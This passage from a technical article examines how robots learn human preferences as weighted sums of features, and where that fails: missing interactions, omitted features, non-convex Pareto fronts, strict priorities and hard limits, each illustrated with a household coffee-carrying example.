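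The gains were 5 to 15 points when the context affected one feature, and 4 to 10 points when it affected all three. In the one-feature tests, the robot with calibrated features was told which feature depended on the context and asked only about that one. The rival methods didn't have this information, which may partly explain the larger gains.

The tenfold saving also applies only to the last stage of learning. Before that stage, every method received 100 answers, or 300 when the context affected all three features. If another method needs 50 preference questions where calibrated features need five, then with 100 earlier answers the first task takes 150 answers in total, compared with 105 for calibrated features. The saving becomes large only when the same user teaches the robot several tasks.

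The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so the tests show that the method can recover preferences of this form, not that real people have them. Even with these users, the robot sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty, because randomly chosen questions covered those cases poorly.

### What people say they want

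Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance to keep from it. Participants answered 100 questions about each. They then looked at coloured maps of the learned features and rated how well each map matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28.

| Answers used | Average rating |
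|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

Participants clearly preferred the calibrated features, and 50 answers were nearly as good as 100. But participants rated maps of one feature at a time, so the study didn't test whether a robot that added several calibrated features together would behave as they wanted.

Before the questions, participants described their preferences in a sentence or two. All 12 said the distance from the person should depend on the utensil's sharpness. Ten said the distance from the stove should depend on its heat, while the other two described a fixed zone around the stove. The instructions had told participants that they would be teaching the robot how heat or sharpness should affect distance, and some might not have mentioned such a link otherwise, so these answers don't show how common such interactions are.

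For each feature, about half the participants shared a general preference, such as keeping sharper utensils further away, and the rest had more specific preferences. One wanted more distance from a hotter stove except when the robot was holding a spatula. This preference depends on distance, heat and the utensil together, so products of two features can't express it. Because preferences vary, a robot also can't learn the effect of heat from one person and assume it holds for everyone, which limits how much work calibrated features can save.

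Many studies of robot learning can't provide evidence about interactions between features because the researchers decide what participants should want. In the *CRED* (2026) user study, for example, participants had to keep a robot arm from passing over electronics. The researchers scored the result against a linear reward with fixed weights for fruit, accessories, electronics and path length.

*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) describes a more suitable design, in which a four-legged robot learned each user's taste in handshakes. After ten trials, users saw the settings that the robot had identified as their favourite and said whether they were happy, neutral or displeased. A bad rating could reveal that the linear reward didn't fit. However, the features were the handshake settings themselves. If the robot can combine these freely, a linear reward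 is always highest with each setting at one end of its range, so it can't represent a person who likes a moderate handshake.

### Rewards without a fixed shape

Biyik and colleagues built an experiment around this limitation. A robot played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and ten participants gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features of its reward. With a linear reward, the best shot is always at the edge of the robot's range, so that shot can never hit a target in the middle.

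Their alternative is a Gaussian process, which replaces the weighted sum with a function f(speed, angle) that can take almost any smooth shape. It relies on the assumption that shots with similar features have similar rewards. The model measures the similarity of two shots by roughly

exp(−θ × squared distance between their features)

where θ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. An answer about one shot therefore changes the robot's estimates for nearby shots a lot and for distant shots hardly at all. The robot chooses its questions by information gain, as it would with a linear reward.

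Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods and then rated the shot that each method considered best.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The linear reward predicted as many answers as the Gaussian process with random questions, but participants rated its best shot much lower. A reward can predict many comparisons correctly and still give the wrong shot the highest value. The accuracy figures are rough because each participant answered only five test questions.

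The experiment is strong evidence against using a linear reward with these two features, but the task almost guaranteed that result. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward could work if its features were the distances to each target. The designer would then need to know where the targets were, and the robot would have to learn eight weights. The experiment also doesn't isolate interactions, since a reward can capture a preference for medium speed with a curved term for speed and no interaction between features.

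Biyik and colleagues chose the true reward themselves in simulations of driving and of tossing an object. When that reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually matched it. When it was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run.

Gaussian processes work best with few features. Biyik and colleagues point out that the computation becomes heavy as the number of features grows, and the robot needs more answers. If each feature has ten levels, two features make 100 combinations and six make a million. The robot learns little about most combinations from an answer about one of them, whereas with a linear reward every answer affects its estimates for every path.

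The robot can also search for good behaviour without modelling the reward. Dennler and colleagues describe a search method called CMA-ES, in which the robot tries several variations of its current best behaviour, the user ranks them, and the robot moves towards the ones she ranked highest. This could find a medium-speed shot, but the behaviour it finds suits only one situation, so the robot has to search again when the stove heats up. Dennler and colleagues' own method combines this kind of search with a linear reward.

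### When a plain sum is good enough

The repairs make different assumptions and need different numbers of answers. The figures come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the effort involved.

| Repair | Main assumption | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Products of all pairs | Each interaction has the shape of a product | About 100 for four features, by Shi and Knox's formula |
| Generalized additive independence | The designer knows which attributes belong together | 40 to 50 for 378 numbers, with simulated users |
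| Calibrated features | The context reshapes each feature, and the weights stay fixed | 50 to 100 per feature, then 5 to 10 for the weights |
| Gaussian process | Similar features mean similar rewards | 15 for two features |

Defenders of the linear reward reply that a designer can put the complexity into the features. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), for example, the features come from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each motion into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the motion. The researchers used four numbers for a robot arm and six for a small social robot, and estimated users' preferences from their rankings. However, they tuned the autoencoder to reconstruct motions accurately, which doesn't guarantee that people's preferences are additive in its features. Features learned only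 from motions also can't show whether the stove is hot.

A better defence is that ignoring an interaction often does little harm. In the mug example, if a share p of the mugs are full, the best single penalty for tilt is 10p points, and Ana loses an average of 5p(1 − p) points per trip. That is worth 1.25 seconds of her time when half the mugs are full, and less than half a second when 90% are. Few people would answer another 50 questions to save half a second per trip. With only ten answers, a simple reward may well work better than a flexible one that the robot has estimated badly.

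But the robot can fail seriously even when the average loss is low. If only 10% of the mugs are full, the average loss is again less than half a second, but the best single penalty is now just 1 point. The robot will keep a full mug level only if this takes less than a second, so it will spill nine out of ten full mugs. A similar problem can arise with a stove that is usually off, because the robot learns mostly from situations in which distance from the stove doesn't matter.

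It therefore makes sense for the designer to add by hand the few interactions that involve danger, such as fullness with tilt and heat with closeness to the stove, and to use a plain sum for the rest. The robot can look for other interactions by fitting its user's answers separately in two contexts. If Ana's answers seem random when the robot pools them but consistent when it separates full mugs from empty ones, the reward is probably missing an interaction. As future work, Biyik and colleagues suggest having the robot estimate the probability that its user's reward is linear and choose its questions accordingly.

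## What if the list of features leaves something out?

A designer can repair a missing interaction by combining features the robot already has, but that doesn't help if the user cares about something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose Ana has a pale rug between the kitchen and her desk and doesn't want coffee carried over it. The robot has features for time, the laptop's exposure and its closeness to her, but none for the rug.

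Suppose the robot already has Ana's correct weights, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). It plans a straight path over the rug, with scores of (0.4, 0.1, 0.3). Ana pushes it around the rug, and the new path scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). Only the time score has changed, so the correction update, with a step size of 0.5, lowers the weight on time from 0.3 to 0.1. The robot still prefers the quicker path over the rug, so Ana has to push it again. The weight falls to −0.1, and the robot now behaves as if she prefers slower paths.

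The mistake also affects the robot's choices in rooms without a rug. After the first push alone, the ratio of the laptop weight to the time weight rises from 2 to 6, so the robot will spend 36 seconds instead of 12 to reduce the laptop's exposure by 0.1. Among the three mug paths, it now takes C instead of B, although Ana's push had nothing to do with her laptop.

More data of the same kind won't correct this. Suppose the missing feature m changes in step with the known features, apart from a leftover e:

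Δφ_m = b_1 Δφ_1 + … + b_n Δφ_n + e

The true change in the person's cost is then

Σ_i w_i Δφ_i + w_m Δφ_m = Σ_i (w_i + b_i w_m) Δφ_i + w_m e

A robot that knows only the first n features will learn roughly w_i + b_i w_m in place of each w_i, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The part of the missing feature that the known features don't predict will look like noise in the person's choices. If the rug has a weight of 0.2, and each detour adds 0.4 to the time score and reduces the rug's exposure from 1 to 0, then b for time is −1 / 0.4 = −2.5. The learned weight on time approaches 0.3 − 2.5 × 0.2 = −0.2.

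The numbers b_i depend on the room. If the only way around another rug passed close to Ana, the robot would conclude that she likes having it near her.

### Learning less from unexplained input

A robot can limit the damage by checking whether any of its possible weights explain what the person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with β, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model. Most methods fix β in advance. Theirs estimates it together with the weights, by Bayes' rule:

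P(w, β | input) ∝ P(input | w, β) P(w, β)

Every set of weights has the same length, because otherwise larger weights could have the same effect as a larger β. If the input looks like a bad choice even under the best weights, the robot assigns more probability to low values of β. At β = 0, the input carries no information about the weights, so the robot keeps its earlier beliefs about them.

Suppose the robot knows that its user is Ana, Ben or Cai, and the user demonstrates a path D that winds around the rug and scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.4). This is a poor path for all three. With β = 10, Ana would choose it over A, B and C 2.6% of the time, Ben 1.2% and Cai 3.8%. With β = 0, each would choose it 25% of the time. If the robot initially considers both values of β equally likely, it now gives β = 0 a probability of 91%.

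| User | Before | After, with β fixed at 10 | After, with β estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.333 | 0.345 | 0.334 |
| Ben | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.317 |
| Cai | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.348 |

With a fixed β, the robot takes a demonstration about the rug as fairly good evidence that its user is Cai. If it estimates β instead, it correctly learns almost nothing from the demonstration. It could also stop and ask the person what she meant.

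This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react while somebody is pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, where the idea first appeared, uses a shortcut based on effort. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* gives the example of a person who pushes the arm away from her body. The push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so a robot with no feature for distance to people learns to carry things lower. But somebody who wanted that would have pushed straight down, with less force. In the 2020 version, the estimate is

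β̂ = k / [2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ says how much the person minds effort. If ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u*‖² is 9, the difference is 1. If ‖u*‖² is only 1, the difference is 9, and β̂ is a ninth as large.

From recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers know, the robot learns which values of β̂ to expect when a known feature explains a push and when none does. It then multiplies the usual update by p, the probability that a known feature explains this one:

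w ← w − α p [φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

If p were 0.1 for Ana's first push, her weight on time would fall only to 0.28, and the robot would still take path B past her laptop. However, the rug may be a hard case for this test, because almost any sideways push lengthens the path, so Ana's could look like an efficient way to ask for a slower trip.

### Tests with demonstrations and pushes

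Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it assigned about equal probability to all weights and the most probability to the lowest values of β.

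A study with 12 other participants compared the new update for pushes with the ordinary one. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature the participant had to correct.

- When the feature was missing, the robot's path ended up significantly closer to the desired one with the new update (p = 0.001).
- When the robot had the feature, the two updates did equally well (p = 0.9991).
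- Participants reported less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think the robot understood the task or completed it any better.

The last result makes sense because the method only prevents the robot from learning something wrong. Ana's robot would keep its good weights but still carry coffee over the rug.

### A missing feature or a careless person?

β may be low because the person is careless, the robot lacks a feature, or the Boltzmann model describes her choices badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the last two. A missing interaction can also produce a low β, as it did when Ana seemed to answer at random about tilted mugs.

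Good teachers can look careless even when the list includes the feature they care about. When participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance at every moment, so the ideal demonstration would have lowered the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. A single natural demonstration left the weights unclear, though all 12 together led to the right ones.

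The opposite mistake is more worrying. When participants started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also stayed far from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. A known feature that varies with the missing one can therefore completely hide the fact that a feature is missing.

Repeating a question can reveal carelessness. A careless person will give different answers, whereas Ana will send the robot around the rug every time. If her choices are consistent but no weights fit them, the reward probably has the wrong form or lacks a feature.

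Ruling out implausible weights in advance also helps. Suppose Ana prefers a path that is slower and no better on any other listed feature. If the designer allows negative cost weights, a dislike of speed explains her choice perfectly. Forbidding them leaves nothing on the robot's list that can explain it.

### Teaching the missing feature

When the robot suspects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called feature expansive reward learning. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*, which are short movements from a place where the feature is high to a place where it is low. Ana would move the robot's hand from above the middle of the rug to beyond the edge, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

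Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so each trace gives many comparisons. A trace with 31 states, about the average in their experiments, gives 465 pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. A second part of the training gives all starting points the same high value and all end points the same low value, unless the person specifies otherwise.

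The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and reconsiders the push it couldn't explain. Ana's push changed the rug score from 1 to 0, so with a step size of 0.5 the rug gets a weight of 0.5. The robot updates only the new feature's weight, so her weight on time stays at 0.3. If it updated every weight, the time weight would still fall to 0.1. Any earlier pushes that the robot had misread would still affect the weights, unless it saved them and learned from them again.

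Bobu and colleagues first themselves taught a real robot arm six features. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as the distance from a laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

Twelve other people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features, giving ten traces for each. They used a simulator because the pandemic ruled out a study with the real arm. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.096), although with 12 participants this doesn't show that the two sets were equally good.

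It matters more whether the taught features lead to better rewards. To test this, the researchers compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations.

| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by researchers | Features taught by participants |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Closer to the true reward | Closer to the true reward |
| The whole reward, feature by feature | Closer to the true reward | No reliable difference |

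In the tests with participants' features, the researchers supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights. They also gave the rival method their own demonstrations on the real arm, which put the participants' features at a disadvantage. The results support adding one feature to a mostly correct list much more than they support having a novice build the whole list.

The researchers also told participants which features to teach, whereas Ana would have to work out for herself that the robot doesn't know about the rug. That should be easy for someone who has just pushed the robot off a rug, but a concern such as comfort has no obvious place to start a trace.

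### Learning features from comparisons

Katz and colleagues learn a missing feature without asking the user to teach it separately. Their driving reward combines four hand-written features with one computed by a neural network. The robot uses the user's answers to "which drive do you prefer?" both to train the network and to adjust the weights on all five features.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation and 75 for testing. The extra feature made the predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. Adding more than one learned feature did not significantly improve accuracy further.

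A household user won't answer 100 questions about each task. The network also received only the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, so it could learn new features from these measurements but couldn't learn that a user cared about anything else. A robot that doesn't record where the rug is can't learn a feature that depends on the rug, however many comparisons the user makes.

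The learned feature also makes the other weights harder to interpret. For one driver, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, which the hand-written heading feature already rewarded. The heading weight then no longer measured how much that driver cared about heading, because the network accounted for part of that preference.

### Rewards without predefined features

Mehta and Losey use a neural network to compute the whole reward from the state. To train it, the robot makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstration or correction, and the network learns to give the person's version a higher reward than the copies. The robot trains three such networks and asks the person to compare paths that the networks score differently.

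In one experiment, 15 simulated users taught a robot arm to carry coffee close to the table or to avoid a laptop, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The robot's regret was about the same as that of a weighted-sum learner given all the relevant features. This is impressive for six inputs, but each task involved one main concern, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the network would learn to trade off several concerns.

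With a network, nobody has to think of the rug beforehand, provided that the robot's state includes the rug's position. But Ana can no longer read her weights, and she can't correct one concern without risking changes to the others. A network trained in one room may also learn to avoid a certain part of the floor instead of the rug, and the mistake would show only when somebody moved the rug. Mehta and Losey's network can take known features as extra inputs, which may help it learn, but it still doesn't give each feature a single weight.

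### Features from language models

A language model could suggest features before the user has to teach the robot anything. Its training text includes a lot about coffee and rugs, so it could list stains as a possible concern. But the robot also needs a formula for calculating each feature from its measurements, and a plausible formula can still be wrong.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a simulated walking task in which a language model wrote a reward from a list of the available physical measurements and constants for standing height and walking speed. The model chose the right three quantities, which were forward speed, uprightness and torso height, and combined them in a weighted sum. But its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither was a mistake in this task. The robot therefore had to unlearn part of the suggested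 reward before it could improve on it. In a household, the user's answers would have to correct such errors, but a robot that learns only weights can't change the shape of a feature.

Language models can also narrow down what the robot already measures. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks which parts of the robot's state matter, so the learned reward can ignore the rest. The simulated users cared about up to five features, including a mug's angle and its distance from the person's face. Giving the reward network the instruction as an extra input wasn't enough, because the network still picked up accidental correlations. Masking helps with irrelevant measurements but can't supply a missing one.

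Neither method tests whether a language model can predict what a particular user cares about. Many people would worry about coffee on a pale rug, so a model might well suggest it. It is much less likely to predict that Ana wants the robot to stay away from a certain chair because her cat sleeps there. The robot in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* can add such a feature after she complains, so the designer needs less foresight, but the robot has to do something she dislikes first.

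### How long should the list be?

Including every feature that anybody could care about could avoid the serious harm of leaving one out, but it would mean asking the user more questions, because each extra feature needs a weight. By Shi and Knox's formula, a list of twenty features would take about 220 questions.

The longer the list, the more likely it is that some irrelevant feature gets weight by chance. Suppose Ana answers ten questions and only four features matter to her. Suppose also that each irrelevant feature is equally likely to favour either path in a question, independently of the others. The chance that an irrelevant feature favours the path she chose in at least eight questions, or the path she rejected in at least eight, is about 11%. If the list has ten features, six are irrelevant, and the chance that at least one of them is this consistent is 50%. If the list has twenty,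 sixteen are irrelevant, and the chance is 84%.

A long list also makes omissions harder to detect, because the more features the robot has, the more likely some combination of weights will explain a push meant to correct something not on the list. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on detecting missing features. They conclude that robots with more flexible rewards need more, and more varied, input before they can detect that no combination of weights fits.

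A robot with one user and few answers to learn from should probably start with a short list of common concerns and add a feature when the user repeatedly does something the list can't explain. It should also save complete recordings of the paths involved. If it keeps only their scores for time, laptop and person, it can't later calculate which paths crossed the rug.

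## Can a weighted sum produce every compromise a person might want?

Even if the designer has thought of every feature that matters to Ana, and the robot may use any weights, the robot can still be unable to choose the path she wants. Some sensible compromises are not the best option under any weighted sum, so more data won't help.

Suppose a tall vase stands between the kitchen and Ana's desk. Path X passes close to it on the left, path Y passes it on the right with more room, and path Z goes all the way around the sofa.

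| Path | Extra time | Distance from the vase | Time cost | Closeness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 s | 10 cm | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 12 s | 30 cm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 20 s | 60 cm | 1 | 0 |

All three paths are Pareto-optimal because any path with a lower cost than another on one feature has a higher cost on the other. Let w be the weight on time and 1 − w the weight on closeness. The total cost is then 1 − w for X, w for Z, and 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 for Y. Because w and 1 − w add up to 1, the smaller of them is at most 0.5, so either X or Z always has a total cost at least 0.1 lower than Y's.

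Going from X to Y adds 20 cm and takes 12 more seconds, or 0.6 seconds per centimetre. Going from Y to Z adds another 30 cm and takes 8 more seconds, or about 0.27 seconds per centimetre. A weighted sum gives every centimetre the same value, so if the first 20 cm are worth the wait, the next 30 must be too, but Ana may think that 30 cm is enough.

Her preferences can even be additive. If the robot squares each cost before adding them, X and Z cost 1 each and Y costs 0.72, so Y wins. A designer who knows the right curve can build it into the features, but a mild curve such as squaring won't make every compromise win. A path that scores (0.8, 0.8) would total 1.28 and still lose.

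### Pareto fronts with dents

The Pareto front is the set of scores of all the Pareto-optimal paths. On a graph with time on one axis and closeness on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. To find the best path, the planner in effect slides this line towards the origin and picks the last path it touches. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in terms of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around all the points. A weighted sum can choose only paths on the part of the hull's edge that faces the origin. For the three vase paths, the hull is a triangle. Path Y is one of its corners, but it lies on the far side of the line from X to Z, away from the origin, so a weighted sum cannot choose it.

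The sliding line can reach every point on a convex front because the front bulges towards the origin. If the front is non-convex, it has dents, and the line misses the points in them.

A front is certain to be convex if the average of any two allowed paths is also allowed and scores at least as well on each feature as the average of their scores. Obstacles break this condition because if one path passes to the left of the vase and another to the right, their point-by-point average may go straight through it. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) illustrate this with a robot that has to get past two obstacles by a path that is short but stays away from them. Some of the best trade-offs lie in a dent in the front, and no weights produce them.

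A weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal path even when some costs are not convex, although Wilde and colleagues state that it always misses some. If a single path is best on every cost, it is the only Pareto-optimal path, and the sum finds it whether or not the costs are convex. Obstacles don't guarantee a non-convex Pareto front either. The simplest test room in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) contains obstacles, but its front for path length and clearance is convex.

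### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

Wilde and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a weighted maximum, which specialists in optimisation call Chebyshev scalarization:

c(ξ) = max_i w_i φ_i(ξ) + ρ Σ_i φ_i(ξ)

The first term is the largest of the weighted costs. When both weights are 0.5, this term is 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so the robot chooses Y. It would choose Y for any weight on time between 0.375 and 0.625.

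The second term, with a very small ρ, breaks ties. Without this term, a path with costs of (0.6, 0.3) would score the same as Y, even though that path is just as quick and stays farther from the vase.

With the right weights, a weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal path. To select a particular path, the designer chooses weights that make all its weighted costs equal. Any path with a lower maximum would then have to be better on every cost, which is impossible if the chosen path is Pareto-optimal. This argument needs a slight adjustment when a cost is exactly zero. A weighted maximum needs no more weights than a weighted sum.

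Wilde and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation by drawing 200 random sets of weights for each task and planning a path for each set.

| Task | Largest gap on the front, sum | Largest gap, maximum | Distinct paths, sum | Distinct paths, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 0.49 | 0.15 | 9 | 17 |
| Driving | 0.52 | 0.28 | 22 | 29 |
| Roadmap, total closeness | 0.26 | 0.19 | 11 | 40 |
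| Roadmap, closest approach | 0.42 | 0.20 | 6 | 10 |

The gap is the largest distance, in normalised costs, from any point on the front to the nearest path the method found. The maximum did better in every task, including the one whose feature adds up closeness along the whole path, so the problem isn't limited to features that record only the worst moment.

However, the weights in a maximum are not exchange rates, and the resulting preferences can be strange. Suppose Ana's robot uses equal weights and ρ = 0.01, and a new path opens up that takes no extra time and passes 29 cm from the vase. Its costs are (0, 0.62), for a total of about 0.316, while Y's total is 0.312. The robot therefore chooses Y, which takes 12 seconds longer and passes only one centimetre farther from the vase, because the largest weighted cost almost entirely determines the total. So although a weighted maximum can select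 every reasonable path, it may not describe well how people compare paths.

### Why planning with a maximum is harder

A planner often represents a room as a graph, a network of places joined by short moves. A weighted sum gives each move a single penalty, so for each place the planner only has to keep the route with the lowest total penalty.

With a maximum, this shortcut can discard the best path. Suppose the weights are equal, one way of reaching the doorway has costs of (0.1, 0.5) so far, and another has costs of (0.4, 0.3). The second is better so far because its larger cost is 0.4, not 0.5. If the rest of the trip adds 0.5 to the time cost, the totals are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3), and the first is better. The planner has to keep both.

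Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the best path on a graph under a weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Their exact planner keeps every partial path that no other partial path beats, and the number of these can grow exponentially. A faster version keeps at most a fixed number of partial paths for each place. On a roadmap of 2,000 places, keeping 50 per place gave almost optimal paths in under three seconds on average, about 250 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. Using an estimate of the remaining distance cut the average to under half a second.

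Planners that adjust a continuous path don't have this difficulty. They can minimise an extra variable t while requiring every weighted cost to be at most t. This is not fundamentally harder than minimising the sum.

Kalavadia and colleagues have since made planning on graphs much faster. Their planner starts with a rough path, then repeatedly cuts out a stretch and reconnects the ends using an ordinary weighted-sum search with new weights. It keeps track of the path with the lowest weighted maximum. This works because the front for a short stretch is often convex even when the front for the whole trip is not.

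| Task | Exact planner | New planner | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, two costs | 41.4 s | 9.1 s | 0.7% |
| Large cluttered room, three costs | 84.5 s | 6.9 s | 2.7% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, three costs | 1,048.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.1% |

The kitchen task is close to what a household robot has to do. The simulated arm had to move from a countertop to the sink by a short path while keeping its hand low and away from the stove. Waiting 2.7 seconds before the arm starts to move is acceptable, but it would be too slow for a robot that has to replan while somebody is pushing it.

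Razzaq and colleagues argue that it is hard to predict which trade-off a weighted maximum will produce for a given set of weights. One of their planners uses no weights and looks for the whole Pareto front in a single search. For each small region of the robot's possible states, it keeps several partial paths with different trade-offs instead of only the best one.

Razzaq and colleagues compared the new planner with a weighted-sum planner that they ran 101 times with evenly spaced weights. In a room with three kinds of route, the weighted runs produced only two clusters of paths, at the extremes of the trade-off, while the new planner found paths of all three kinds. In a cluttered room, a single 30-second run of the new planner found 124 Pareto-optimal paths and covered the Pareto front better than all 101 weighted runs, which took 3,030 seconds in total. The weighted runs did worse there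 partly because path length had a larger range than the other cost, so about half of the weightings led to the same path. The comparisons did not include a weighted maximum.

### Strict priorities

Some people don't want a compromise. Ana may want the robot to stay as far from her as possible and to consider time only when choosing between paths that are equally far away. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

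Preferences of this kind conflict with the technical conditions for an additive reward. Razzaq and colleagues also prove that when the costs are continuous, no function of any form that assigns a single number to each outcome can represent these preferences. They start by supposing that such a function exists. For each level of closeness, it would give a higher number to a trip with no delay than to one with a second's delay, leaving an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because closeness always takes priority. Each interval would contain a fraction, so every level of closeness would have a different fraction. This is impossible because the levels are real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions.

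A weighted sum can give one feature strict priority over another when both are scored in whole numbers over a limited range. If closeness and delay are each scored from 0 to 10, weights of 11 and 1 make a single step of closeness outweigh any possible difference in delay.

When costs are continuous, a designer can try giving the less important feature a very small weight. Razzaq and colleagues tested this in a room with two corridors, one slightly roomier and the other shorter, where clearance was meant to take priority over path length. With a weight of 1 on clearance and 0.01 on length, the planner's paths varied widely in length. This may be partly due to the search, which had only 30 seconds and in which shortening the path barely reduced the total cost. With the length weight raised to 0.05, the planner tended to choose the shorter corridor and gave up clearance, which was a consequence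 of the weights. A planner with an explicit order of priorities consistently took short paths through the roomier corridor.

People rarely want strict priorities applied literally. Two paths almost never keep exactly the same distance from Ana, so the robot would accept any delay to stay another millimetre away. Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat costs within a small tolerance of the best one as equal. This works well for two costs but can fail for three. Among the paths that pass the first test, one may do so well on the second cost that the path the person wants falls outside the tolerance, and the robot rejects that path without comparing the two on the third cost.

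*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives a more practical example. A delivery robot should keep off the lawn unless the only other route crosses a kerb it can't climb. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 100 for the kerb and 1 for each metre of grass. The robot behaves correctly on short trips, but if avoiding the kerb means crossing 120 metres of grass, it will try the kerb. Fixed weights preserve the order of priority only if the designer knows how large each total penalty can become.

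Jia and How's method leaves the trained robot policy unchanged and adjusts its planned paths as it generates them, so that reducing the lawn cost doesn't, to a first approximation, increase the kerb cost. It then filters the candidate paths by one priority after another. On simulated deliveries, the method followed the preference much better than weighted sums they had tuned. When the costs had similar ranges from one task to the next, as they did when a robot arm handled objects, a well-tuned fixed weight did just as well, though explicit priorities worked over a wider range of settings.

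### Hard limits

A weighted sum can only approximate a strict limit such as "never touch the person." Suppose the designer gives touching Ana the same penalty as waiting ten minutes. If she is standing in the doorway during a fifteen-minute phone call, the robot will brush past her. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the robot would still brush past her during a long enough call. A robot with a strict limit would wait or ask her to move.

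Limits can also produce the compromises that a sum misses. If Ana tells the robot to stay at least 30 cm from the vase and otherwise be quick, it rules out X and chooses Y over Z. That instruction is much easier for her to give, and for the designer to check, than a set of weights for a maximum.

But an ordinary planner may fail to find a path within the limits, for the same reason it can fail with a maximum. If it keeps only the shortest way of reaching a narrow passage, that way may already have used up most of what another limit allows. In a test of this by Razzaq and colleagues, a standard planner found an acceptable path in 11 of 100 runs. Their planner for limits, which keeps several partial paths, found one in all 100.

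The designer also has to decide what the robot should do when no path satisfies the limit. People move unpredictably, so a robot working near Ana can rarely reduce the chance of contact to zero. In practice, "never" has to become a maximum probability of contact or a minimum distance, and someone has to choose that value.

### How much does the sum miss?

The weighted sum is simple and, with positive weights, always chooses a Pareto-optimal option. Botros, Wilde and colleagues keep it for these reasons in *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, while acknowledging that it can't reach every point on a non-convex front. They also show that a gap between the paths a robot finds can come from the choice of weights rather than a dent in the front. When they planned paths that trade off length against jerkiness, evenly spaced weights gave many similar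 paths and left a large gap, which better-chosen weights filled. Some of the gaps in the comparison by Wilde and colleagues, especially in driving, may likewise come from the random choice of weights.

The missing paths also make less difference on a broader measure called coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of costs that at least one of the paths found can match or beat. In the driving task, coverage was 0.95 with the sum and 0.97 with the maximum. In one of Kalavadia and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.68 with the sum and 0.77 with the maximum, but adding a third cost narrowed the gap to 0.77 and 0.79. Even when coverage is high, the sum can still miss the path a particular user prefers.

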